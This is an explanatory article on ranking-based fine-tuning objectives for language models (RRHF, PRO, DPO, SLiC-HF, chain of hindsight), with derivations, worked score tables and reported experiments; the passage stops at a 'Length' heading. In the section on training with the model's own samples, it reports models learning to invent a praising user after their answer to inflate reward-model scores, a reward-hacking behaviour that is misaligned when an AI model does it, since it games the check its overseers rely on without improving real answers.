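# Ranking-based objectives for fine-tuning language models, compared with direct preference optimisation and chain of hindsight

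## How a language model scores a response

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text before it. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen dataset until it answers questions or holds a conversation the way they want. In one kind of fine-tuning, a person, or sometimes another model, ranks two or more responses to the same prompt, and training then moves the language model towards the better ones.

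Until 2023, the usual way to fine-tune a language model on ranked responses was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which involves several stages and several models. That year, a number of groups proposed learning from the ranking without reinforcement learning. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that the model itself gives to the ranked responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared how far those probabilities had moved from the ones a frozen copy of the model gives. Chain of hindsight writes the ranking into the training text. All of these methods rely on a language model's ability to score text as well as write it. The first experiments used models of about 6 or 7 billion parameters, which is small now.

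### Tokens and log-probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I just got a funky phone case!" This sentence has nine tokens because "funky" splits into "fun" and "ky", the other six words stay whole, and the exclamation mark is a token.

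At every position the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, define it. Multiplying hundreds of numbers below one gives a result too small to be handy, so in practice everyone takes logarithms, and the product becomes a sum:

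$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (which may be a whole conversation so far), $y$ is the response, $|y|$ is its number of tokens, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$. The model is written $\pi$ and is called the policy in reinforcement learning. Each term in the sum is zero or negative. For example, a token with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6. A total closer to zero means a more probable response.

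The model computes this score in a single pass over the prompt and the response, without generating any text, so the response can come from a person, another model or the model's own earlier output. Ranking methods depend on this because their training data often mixes responses from all three sources.

### Supervised fine-tuning and its blind spot

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest use of the sum above. The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model to make those responses more probable, token by token. The loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, averaged over the examples. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) explains that the prompt's tokens add nothing to this loss, so the model reads them but isn't trained to predict them.

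SFT treats every response in its dataset as correct, and its loss has no term for a wrong one. If the data are preference pairs, in which one of two responses to a prompt is labelled as better, SFT can use only the preferred response. Raising that response's probability lowers the total probability of all other responses, since probabilities must sum to one. But the reduction is spread over every other possible text, and a rejected response that shares most of its wording with the preferred one may even become more likely. Yuan and colleagues describe SFT as the degenerate case of their method in which each prompt has only one response, so there is nothing to rank.

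Imitation can also teach a model to repeat common mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should be able to recognise a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it in half of its answers. They add that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, because many people who could not write a good summary can tell which of two is better. Tone and style are also hard to convey through a single example answer, a limit of SFT that Xiao and Zhu note too.

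### From comparisons to scores

Training needs a numerical score, which a comparison between responses doesn't provide. The usual solution is a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. In the common design that Xiao and Zhu describe, the reward model is a language model with a different last step, a linear layer that turns the internal representation at the final token into the score.

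The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that one response beats another as a function of their two scores, written $r_1$ and $r_2$ for short:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. In a prompt borrowed from Xiao and colleagues, someone asks for a drink suggestion. Suppose one response proposes coffee, the other proposes tea, and 70 per cent of labellers choose coffee. A score gap of 0.85 in favour of coffee reproduces that split, since $\sigma(0.85) \approx 0.7$. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula, so the loss on each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

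The formula uses only the difference between scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every preference unchanged. A score of 3 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and the comparisons give no basis for judging a response to one prompt against a response to another.

When labellers rank more than two responses, the result is a ranked list, and the Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to cover it. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For $K$ responses in the order $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K$, the probability of the ranking is

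$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With $K=2$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If three responses have scores 2, 1 and 0, the first is ranked top with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0) \approx 0.67$. The second is then ranked above the third with probability 0.73, so the full order has probability 0.49. The reverse order has a probability of about 0.02.

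Both models assume that each response has one fixed score, so they cannot represent a cycle in which most labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also assume that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is on the list. Real people can violate these assumptions, but developers accept them because the formulas are simple and turn comparisons into a loss that a network can minimise.

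### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF runs these parts in order, with SFT first, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. In the last phase the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This algorithm is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), though Winata and colleagues list several substitutes. Because the reward arrives only when a response is complete, PPO also trains a value model, which predicts the reward from an unfinished response. PPO raises the probability of tokens that lead to a better result than predicted and lowers the probability of those that lead to a worse one, clipping each adjustment to keep it small. It normally keeps four models in memory: the policy (the language model being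 trained), the value model, the reward model, and a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of four 7-billion-parameter models take about 56 gigabytes, not counting anything else that training has to store. Yuan and colleagues give this memory use, along with PPO's sensitivity to its settings, as their reason for seeking a method that needs only one or two models. Xiao and Zhu say the reference model writes the responses, whereas Yuan and colleagues say the policy does, and in their own PPO runs they refresh the sampling copy from the policy every few updates. The second account fits the usual objective better, because that objective averages the reward over the policy's own outputs.

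The main use of the reference model is a penalty. In place of the plain reward, the policy trains on

$$r(x,y) - \beta \big( \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become much more probable than it was under the reference model pays for it. Xiao and colleagues show why something of the kind is necessary. Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer one response and 49 per cent prefer another. The reward model, if accurate, scores the first very slightly higher, and a policy that maximises reward with no penalty ends up giving the first response every time. They also object to the standard penalty itself: the reference model has leanings of its own, and the penalty passes them on to the finished model, so that a minority preference can still all but vanish. Rafailov and colleagues see the penalty more favourably,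 as a way to keep the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve some variety in its answers.

### Three scores for one response

Methods that don't use a reward model score each response with the language model instead. There are three common ways to do this.

The summed score is the log-probability of the whole response, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which SFT raises. The length-normalised score divides this by the number of tokens to give an average, $\log \pi(y \mid x) / |y|$. Yuan and colleagues use this score. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also uses it in its method, PRO, which trains on ranked lists of any length. The reference-relative score is $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the same difference that appears in the RLHF penalty. Rafailov and colleagues multiply it by $\beta$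 and treat the result as a reward implicit in the language model.

These scores can rank the same responses in completely different orders. Suppose people have ranked three responses to one prompt in the order A, B, C, and preference training has already moved the model slightly away from its reference copy.

| Response | Tokens | Summed score | Summed score under the reference model | Length-normalised score | Reference-relative score |
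|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 20 | −30 | −32 | −1.5 | +2 |
| B | 40 | −40 | −39 | −1.0 | −1 |
| C (worst) | 10 | −12 | −12 | −1.2 | 0 |

The summed scores put the responses in the order C, A, B. Each token can only lower the sum, so short responses have a large advantage, and C comes first mainly because it has ten tokens. The order correctly reflects how likely the model is to write each exact text, with C by far the most probable, but it is weak evidence of quality.

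Dividing by length removes that advantage and gives the order B, C, A. However, it also means that filler can raise a response's score without improving its content. For example, appending twenty very predictable tokens to response A, each adding −0.5 to the total, lowers the total from −30 to −40 and increases the length from 20 to 40. The average rises from −1.5 to −1.0, the same as B's.

The reference-relative scores order the responses A, C, B. A is about seven times as probable as it was under the reference model ($e^2 \approx 7.4$), B has dropped to a little over a third of its earlier probability, and C's probability has not changed. Length largely cancels because both sums run over the same tokens, although small changes can add up over the extra tokens in a long response. The score measures only the change in a response's probability, so it doesn't show how probable the response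 is. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every response scores zero and the scores give no order.

The choice of score determines which pairs a loss treats as errors. The human ranking contains three pairs: A over B, A over C, and B over C. The summed scores order only the first pair correctly, the length-normalised scores only the last, and the reference-relative scores the first two. With the same data and model, a loss built on length-normalised scores would push A up and B down, while one built on reference-relative scores would mostly adjust B and C, because A and B are already in order. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response has the higher score, is one in three for the summed and length-normalised scores and two in three for the reference-relative scores, so the figure means little unless the reader knows which score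 was used.

The two kinds of score also differ in scale. The length-normalised scores for A and C differ by 0.3, which gives A a 43 per cent chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. The summed scores for the same pair differ by 18, which puts A's chance at about one in 66 million. A loss that uses summed scores would therefore penalise this pair much more heavily than the same loss on length-normalised scores.

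Ranking losses such as RRHF and PRO compare the probabilities the model gives to different responses and penalise the model when their order differs from the human ranking. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) scores each response relative to a reference model, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores of a preferred and a rejected response into a probability of the human choice, and trains the model to raise that probability. Chain of hindsight trains the model by ordinary next-token prediction on texts that contain the responses, labelled in words as good or bad, so it does not compare scores.

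## Collecting responses and ranking them

Ranking losses, DPO and chain of hindsight all learn from responses that exist before a training step begins, so they first need a set of prompts, responses and rankings. The responses can come from the model in training, another model or people, and Yuan and colleagues designed RRHF to learn from all three. PPO learns only from responses generated by the policy it is training, which are called on-policy data. Responses from any other source are off-policy data.

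### Who ranks the responses

Each dialogue in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset has two possible responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. Song and colleagues count about 161,000 training pairs in it. Labels of this kind are noisy. When Yuan and colleagues had several reviewers judge the same comparisons, with ties allowed, two reviewers agreed on average on 57.7 per cent of them and preferred opposite responses on about 16 per cent.

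A reward model can rank thousands of responses cheaply, but it makes errors. The one used in the RRHF experiments was trained on HH labels and picks the human-preferred response in only 68.5 per cent of test pairs. A chatbot can also score responses. To train a model named Wombat, Yuan and colleagues had ChatGPT score five responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, then added up the scores. ChatGPT returned scores that a program could read for about 46,000 of the 52,000 prompts. For mathematics and code, a developer can often check the final answer instead of asking a person or model to judge it.

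If the same reward model ranks the training data and scores the finished model, a high score may only mean that training fitted the reward model's quirks. The RRHF experiments have this weakness. Song and colleagues avoid it by using different reward models for ranking and evaluation.

### Training on the model's own samples

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tested how much the source of the responses matters, using three starting models of 7 billion parameters. The first is LLaMA, Meta's base model, which is not trained to follow instructions. The second is Alpaca, which is LLaMA after SFT on 52,000 instructions with answers. The third is Alpaca after further SFT on the preferred responses in HH. They measured the average score from the reward model, where higher is better and the units are arbitrary.

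After training on only the dataset's two responses per prompt, all three models scored −1.31. LLaMA improved a great deal from −1.89, and the third model improved from −1.46, but Alpaca fell from −1.18.

The researchers then had each starting model write four responses per prompt and ranked these together with the two from the dataset. The models generated their responses with diverse beam search, which follows several probable continuations at once and penalises those that resemble each other. Alpaca reached a score of about −1.02. LLaMA reached only −1.34, slightly worse than without its own samples, which were poor because it had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers also had the trained Alpaca model write new samples, ranked them with the reward model and trained it again, which raised its score to −0.96 in the second round and −0.94 in the third.

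| Responses per prompt (starting model: Alpaca) | Average reward of all training responses | Average reward of the best response per prompt | Reward of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the dataset | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Four own samples | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Four own samples and two from the dataset | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| The same, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
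| The same, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

In the first three rows, the trained model scores almost as well as the best response in each prompt's list. Yuan and colleagues conclude from this that RRHF is a best-of-n learner. Best-of-n sampling is an older method in which a model writes n responses every time someone uses it and a reward model picks one. It works, but it multiplies the computation for every answer by n. On their account, RRHF does this extra computation once, before training, and the trained model then does about as well with a single response. Their formula for this claim puts the maximum outside the average, which would make the trained model equal to the best single source of responses. Their discussion and numbers instead concern the average score of the best response for each prompt, which is higher.

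The claim fits the later rounds poorly. The gap between the trained model and its best training responses is between 0.03 and 0.07 in the first three rows, but grows to 0.19 in the second round and 0.29 in the third. From the first round to the third, the best samples improved by 0.30 and the model by only 0.08. The model's gain from the second round to the third was 0.02, which is smaller than the 0.04 spread across three repeat runs of the first-round recipe.

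Yuan and colleagues attribute this to how they scored the responses. They scored training responses in full but cut test responses off at the end of the first turn, because some models had learned to continue past their answer and invent a user who praises it, which raises the reward model's score. Without the cut, they say, the model's score stays close to the best training score, though they give no figures for this. If that is right, the best-of-n description still holds, but part of what the model learned in later rounds was to raise its score with invented praise, and the real answers barely improved. Human reviewers comparing 100 pairs of responses from the first and second rounds preferred the second in 10 cases and called the other 90 ties.

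When Alpaca generated its four samples by ordinary random sampling instead of diverse beam search, a single round gave a reward of −0.96, the same as two rounds of the original recipe. Resampling far more often, every 32 training steps, raised the reward to 0.34, but the responses became friendly and empty.

### Longer rankings

Song and colleagues asked whether more responses per prompt help, using LLaMA-7B and PRO, their loss for ranked lists. They started from HH's two responses and extended each list to three, four and five, with a reward model sorting the result. They added responses in four ways:

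- up to three responses from Alpaca
- up to three responses from ChatGPT
- one each from Curie (a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3), Alpaca and ChatGPT, with the weakest model first
- responses added in random order, without regard to quality

Longer lists generally gave better results, but the gain depended on which model wrote the added responses. The first Alpaca response brought most of the benefit of adding Alpaca responses, whereas every added ChatGPT response helped. On the evaluation reward model's 0-to-100 scale, the model scored 55.4 after training on the original pairs, 58.7 with one Alpaca response added and 68.0 with one ChatGPT response added. ChatGPT's own answers score 68.5, so here too the trained model ended up close to the best response in its lists.

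With four responses per list, adding one from Curie and one from Alpaca worked better than adding two from Alpaca, although Curie is the weaker model. Song and colleagues attribute this to diversity, arguing that a bad example shows the model what to avoid. With five responses, adding one each from Curie, Alpaca and ChatGPT worked nearly as well as adding three from ChatGPT.

Two features of the set-up make it hard to isolate the effect of list length. In the weakest-first lists, ChatGPT's response is added only at length five, so the last step adds quality as well as length. PRO also includes an SFT term that trains the model to imitate the top response. The weight of this term is 0.05 × (length − 1)², so it rises from 0.05 for a pair to 0.8 for five responses.

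The same researchers also tried adding a fresh sample from the model in training to each list. The score fell from 55.4 to 54.2 on the original pairs and from 58.7 to 57.4 on the lists with an Alpaca response, but rose from 68.0 to 68.4 on those with a ChatGPT response. They suspect that a model has to be strong before its own samples are useful, which is consistent with LLaMA's poor results under RRHF. However, they also never ranked the new sample first, to stop the model overfitting the reward model, so that sample could never serve as the example to imitate.

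### Own samples against borrowed ones

Studies from 2025 and 2026 revisit this question with better controls, mostly using DPO on models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble with borrowed responses. DPO scales the update for each pair by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking of the two responses. *P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination in models that read images, starts from the case where the reference model would almost never write the preferred response. Even a small rise in that response's probability then makes its score relative to the reference very large. The probability of the wrong ranking falls close to zero, and the update shrinks with it.

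If training raises the probability of a preferred response from one in a trillion to one in a million while that of the rejected one stays the same, the reference-relative score is 13.8. With β = 0.1, the update has then shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2 of its full size, although the model still practically never writes the response. At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair gets half of the full update, and a language model never gives any text a probability of exactly zero. *P²-DPO* therefore goes too far in calling it mathematically impossible for DPO to teach such responses, but its argument does show why learning from very unfamiliar responses can stall early.

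Experiments disagree on whether a model learns more from its own responses or from another model's, and the quality of the borrowed responses explains much of the disagreement. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a Mistral base model learned more from the responses of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, than from its own, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, which had already been instruction-tuned, learned more from their own. Borrowed responses help a base model a lot because its own are poor, whereas a tuned model already writes decent ones, so the unfamiliarity of borrowed text matters more.

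*CroCo* (2026) reports that DPO works clearly better on a model's own samples than on another model's. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from DPO on responses by aya-3B, and often gained nothing, whereas DPO on its own samples came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes this to the origin of the responses, not their quality. But aya-3B is a third the size of EuroLLM-9B, so poorer quality could also be the cause.

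*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the data. The borrowed responses came from UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts with answers from models ranging from GPT-4 down to small open ones. For the model's own samples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the same prompts several times, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. The trained models were tested on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and the win rate is corrected for length. Own samples did better on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), while borrowed responses did better on creative writing (by 2.9) and recommendations (by 3.3). The overall win rates were nearly equal, at 27.3 per cent for own samples and 27.9 per cent for borrowed responses.

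An equal mixture of the two reached 29.4 per cent with the same number of pairs, and 20.6 per cent on a second model for which each source alone gave 14 or 15. Variety alone doesn't account for the gain, because when Li and Khashabi made the model's own samples more varied, by raising the randomness of sampling or asking for a different answer each time, both the quality of the samples and the results got worse. Keeping only the best 40 per cent of the borrowed pairs before mixing improved the results further. They caution that they could not search all the training settings and that language-model judges have biases.

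*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also found that quality matters most, specifically the quality of the preferred response. A reward model graded five responses to each prompt from best to worst, and an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs of controlled quality. When the best response was always preferred and the rejected one varied, the AlpacaEval win rate on UltraFeedback prompts stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 per cent. When the worst response was always rejected and the preferred one improved from low to best, the win rate rose from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent. In a further test, holding the preferred responses fixed and widening the gap to the rejected ones added at most 1.4 points.

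They also derive the distribution that minimises DPO's loss, assuming that preferred and rejected responses are independent draws:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the distribution of preferred responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, everything cancels except $\pi_w$, and the trained model imitates the source of the preferred responses, much as it would under SFT. With the usual β of 0.03 to 0.1 the terms no longer cancel, but a related experiment also found similar results for DPO and SFT. DPO with fixed preferred responses and fresh rejected samples from the current model reached a win rate of 37.6 per cent, against 35.8 for plain SFT on the preferred responses.

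Adding the model's own samples still helped. When Pan and colleagues made them a tenth of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent where the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent where they were poor. A fifth did no better than a tenth, and the score on a test of truthfulness fell by about two points. Li and Khashabi found that a half worked best, so there is no settled ratio. Finding good preferred responses should come first, and a modest share of the model's own samples is then worth trying, especially for mathematics and code.

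### What a rating adds to an order

A ranking says which response is better but not by how much. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the rating gap, which is the preferred response's rating minus the rejected one's. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the difference between the reference-relative scores of the two responses and $\Delta_{\hat r}$ for the rating gap. DPO's loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)$. Their first method, RDPO, changes it to

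$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1} \Delta_{\hat r} \right)$$

where a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. The extra term works as a margin that differs from pair to pair. With both settings at 0.1, a pair with a rating gap of 1 needs a score difference of 10 to bring the loss down to where DPO's would be at a difference of zero, and a pair with a gap of 3 needs 30. The model therefore has to separate a lopsided pair much further than a close one.

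A ranking alone carries very little of this information when the gap between responses is large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that is better by 5 wins 99.3 per cent of the time and one that is better by 10 wins 99.995 per cent. Telling these apart from wins and losses takes hundreds of comparisons, but accurate ratings show the difference directly. Viano and colleagues prove that the number of pairs known ranking-only methods need grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and that accurate ratings remove this exponential growth.

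The second method, ML-RDPO, keeps DPO's loss and adds a penalty, $(\Delta_{\hat r} - \beta\Delta_\theta)^2 / 2V$, that pulls the model's score difference towards the rating gap. $V$ is the assumed variance of the rating errors, which the method treats as normally distributed. Since the penalty is a separate term, a developer can leave it out for pairs without ratings.

In tests on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate against GPT-4 in three of the six combinations and ML-RDPO in two. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in up to 30 per cent of pairs, the results worsened quickly with $\beta_1$ at 1/40 but hardly changed at 1/10. With ratings for only half of the pairs, ML-RDPO still beat DPO. Ratings are therefore worth keeping if a judge has already produced them, provided the developer doesn't give them too much weight.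 Both losses use only the difference between the ratings, so they treat two excellent responses the same as two terrible ones with the same gap. The researchers leave that problem open.

### What each method costs to run

Each extra response in a list requires another pass through the model. Yuan and colleagues could fit only one prompt with its six responses on each 80-gigabyte GPU at a time. With eight such GPUs, generating the samples took four to six hours and training took another four to six. The version that resampled every 32 steps took about 30 hours.

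Much of the work on a list is repetition, since the prompt is the same each time. Cho (2026), in *Preference Packing*, puts the prompt into the sequence once, followed by all the responses. An attention mask stops each response from seeing the others, and adjusted position numbers make each one appear to follow directly after the prompt, so the model computes the same result as before. If attention cost grows with the square of sequence length, the cost relative to separate sequences is

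$$\frac{C_{\text{packed}}}{C_{\text{separate}}} = \frac{\left(l_{\text{prompt}} + \sum_k l_k\right)^2}{K \left(l_{\text{prompt}} + \max_k l_k\right)^2}$$

for $K$ responses of lengths $l_k$. With a prompt of 600 tokens and two responses of 100, the ratio is 0.65. With the lengths reversed, a prompt of 100 and responses of 600, it is 1.72, and packing costs more than it saves. For responses of equal length, the formula gives a saving only if each response is shorter than the prompt divided by $\sqrt{K}$. That is about 0.71 of the prompt for a pair and 0.45 for five responses, so the long lists that PRO favours need fairly short answers.

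On three datasets of pairs, with very small models, packing cut training time by about a fifth and peak memory by 20 to 37 per cent. When Cho ran DPO on a model with 72 billion parameters, packing alone made training 1.53 times as fast. Grouping sequences of similar length, a standard technique, made it 2.62 times as fast, and combining the two made it 3.22 times as fast. All the tests used pairs, so the saving on longer lists is predicted but untested. Packing is a poor fit for reasoning models because their responses are usually much longer than their prompts.

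The table below lists what each method needs. A reward model used only to rank responses before training takes up no memory during training. DPO's reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its scores once, store them and train with a single model loaded. Online DPO generates new pairs at every step. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current model writes several responses, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss compares the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

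| Method | Training data | Reward model | Models in memory | Work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking losses | Preference pairs or ranked lists | Optional, for ranking beforehand | 1 | One pass per response |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Optional, for ranking beforehand | 2, or 1 with stored reference scores | Two passes through the policy and two through the reference model |
| Online DPO | Prompts only | Required throughout | 3 | Several new responses, a reward score for each, then DPO's passes |
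| Chain of hindsight | Hindsight sequences: texts with a prompt, its responses and words that label them good or bad | Optional, for ranking beforehand | 1 | One pass over one longer text |
| PPO | Prompts only | Required throughout | 4 | One new response, then passes through all four models |

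## Pairwise ranking losses on the model's own probabilities

The simplest ranking losses compare responses two at a time. Summarisation researchers developed these losses shortly before RRHF and SLiC-HF applied them to human preferences in 2023.

### Ranking summaries by probability

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, first tested BART, a summarisation model with about 400 million parameters. They had it write several summaries of each article in the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, then picked the best and worst by ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written reference. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8 per cent of the time. SFT does not correct this, because its loss does not depend on the order of the summaries.

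Their method adds that order. The model writes 16 candidate summaries of each article, and ROUGE sorts them from $S_1$, the best, to $S_{16}$, the worst. The ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big), \qquad f(S) = \frac{\log \pi(S \mid x)}{|S|^{\alpha}}$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better summary's score is higher by at least the margin $(j-i)\lambda$, and otherwise it adds the shortfall. The margin grows with the gap in rank, so the best summary has to score at least $\lambda$ above the second and $15\lambda$ above the last. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the score corrects for length.

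After training, the model ordered 79.6 per cent of the pairs correctly. The better ordering also helped in beam search, which returns the highest-scoring text it finds. Widening the search from 4 to 100 texts lowered BART's ROUGE-1 score (single-word overlap) from 44.3 to 42.8, because the wider search found more bad summaries that BART scored highly. The same change raised the trained model's score from 47.8 to 48.2. About 3 per cent of the reference summaries contain the words "click here", which BART copied into 96 of its test summaries and the trained model into none.

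The ranking loss cannot replace SFT, because a model trained on it alone could still choose well among existing summaries but could no longer write its own. Liu and colleagues explain that a model writes one token at a time, so it needs to predict each token accurately as well as rank whole texts correctly. They therefore add the SFT loss on the reference summary and multiply the ranking loss by a weight $\gamma$. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.3 without the ranking loss to 46.0 at $\gamma = 1$ and 47.8 at $\gamma = 100$, then fell to 46.8 at $\gamma = 1000$.

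*BRIDO* (2025) uses the same pair of losses and changes only the ranking. It sorts the candidates by their similarity to one another, which is meant to reduce invented content.

### RRHF

Yuan and colleagues took the idea from BRIO and simplified it. For a prompt with several ranked responses, the model computes a length-normalised score $p_i$ for each response, and the loss is

$$L = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x, y_{\text{best},<t})$$

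Here $r_i$ is the reward or rating of response $i$. The first sum covers every pair in which response $i$ ranks below response $j$, which is 15 pairs for a list of six. Each pair adds the amount by which the worse response's score exceeds the better one's, or zero if the better one scores higher. The second sum is the SFT term. BRIO's SFT loss uses a human-written reference, but chatbot prompts often come without one, so RRHF uses the highest-ranked response in the list.

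The researchers left out BRIO's margin because they got good results without it and tuning $\lambda$ takes time. They gave the two terms equal weight after ranking weights of 10 and 100 did worse in preliminary runs. They use only the order of the rewards because, they argue, a comparison is easier to learn than an absolute value and needs no value model.

Yuan and colleagues' reason for having no reference model is less convincing. They consider PPO's penalty redundant because RRHF collects its samples before training, but training still moves the model's probabilities away from where they began, and only the SFT term restrains that movement. When they resampled every 32 steps without a penalty, the model produced friendly but empty responses. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the perplexity of the outputs from 63.8 to 19.8. The reward settled at −0.86, still better than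 in any run that sampled before training. They left the penalty out of the standard recipe because it requires a reference model and adds another setting to tune.

### SLiC-HF

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) also began in summarisation and related tasks, with Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. A year later Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced its similarity measure with human preferences. The loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ is

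$$L = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The scores are summed log-probabilities, with no correction for length. The margin $\delta$ is 1.0, so a pair stops contributing to the ranking loss once the model makes the preferred response about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. In the main version, the SFT model generates eight summaries of each Reddit post, and a ranking model compares them in a knockout tournament, which gives seven pairs. A simpler version, SLiC-HF-direct, trains directly on human-labelled pairs.

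The last term, an SFT loss on a target text $y_{\text{ref}}$, is meant to keep the model near its starting point without a second copy of the weights. The paper gives no value for the term's weight $\lambda$. The target can be the human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples, and the choice made little difference. The ranking model scored the trained model's output above the reference summary in 86.2 per cent of comparisons when the target was human-written and 85.5 per cent when it was the model's own best sample.

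The 2022 experiments support leaving out the reference model, at least for small models. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues compared the SFT term with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, using a summarisation model with about 500 million parameters. Average ROUGE rose by 4.06 per cent with the SFT term, 4.09 per cent with the penalty and 3.48 per cent with neither.

### The two losses on three responses

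In the earlier example, people ranked three responses to one prompt in the order A, B, C. The responses' length-normalised scores are −1.5, −1.0 and −1.2, and their summed scores are −30, −40 and −12.

| Pair (better over worse) | RRHF | SLiC-HF, margin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 30 − 40 < 0, so 0 |
| A over C | −1.2 + 1.5 = 0.3 | 1 + 30 − 12 = 19 |
| B over C | −1.2 + 1.0 < 0, so 0 | 1 + 40 − 12 = 29 |

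RRHF's ranking loss is 0.8. Its SFT term is 30 when summed over the 20 tokens of A, as the paper writes it, so ranking makes up less than 3 per cent of the total loss.

The slopes matter more than the totals because they determine how far each token moves. The SFT term pushes up the log-probability of every token in A with a slope of 1. The ranking loss adds 1/20 for each pair that A is losing, or 0.1 in all, and pushes down B's tokens with a slope of 1/40 and C's with 1/10. The ranking push on the best response is therefore a tenth of the SFT push here, and it shrinks as responses get longer. For a 200-token best response that trails five others, it is 0.025 per token.

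Averaging the SFT term over tokens, as cross-entropy functions in common libraries do by default, reverses this balance. The term falls from 30 to 1.5, and its push on each token of A falls to 0.05, half the push from ranking. Anyone implementing RRHF from the formula has to choose between summing and averaging, and the best weight for one won't suit the other. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) prints the loss with an adjustable weight on the SFT term. The original loss has no such weight.

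A margin chosen for one type of score can't be reused for another. For two responses of 100 tokens, a gap of 1 in length-normalised score is a gap of 100 in summed score, which is far too large a margin to require.

### Length

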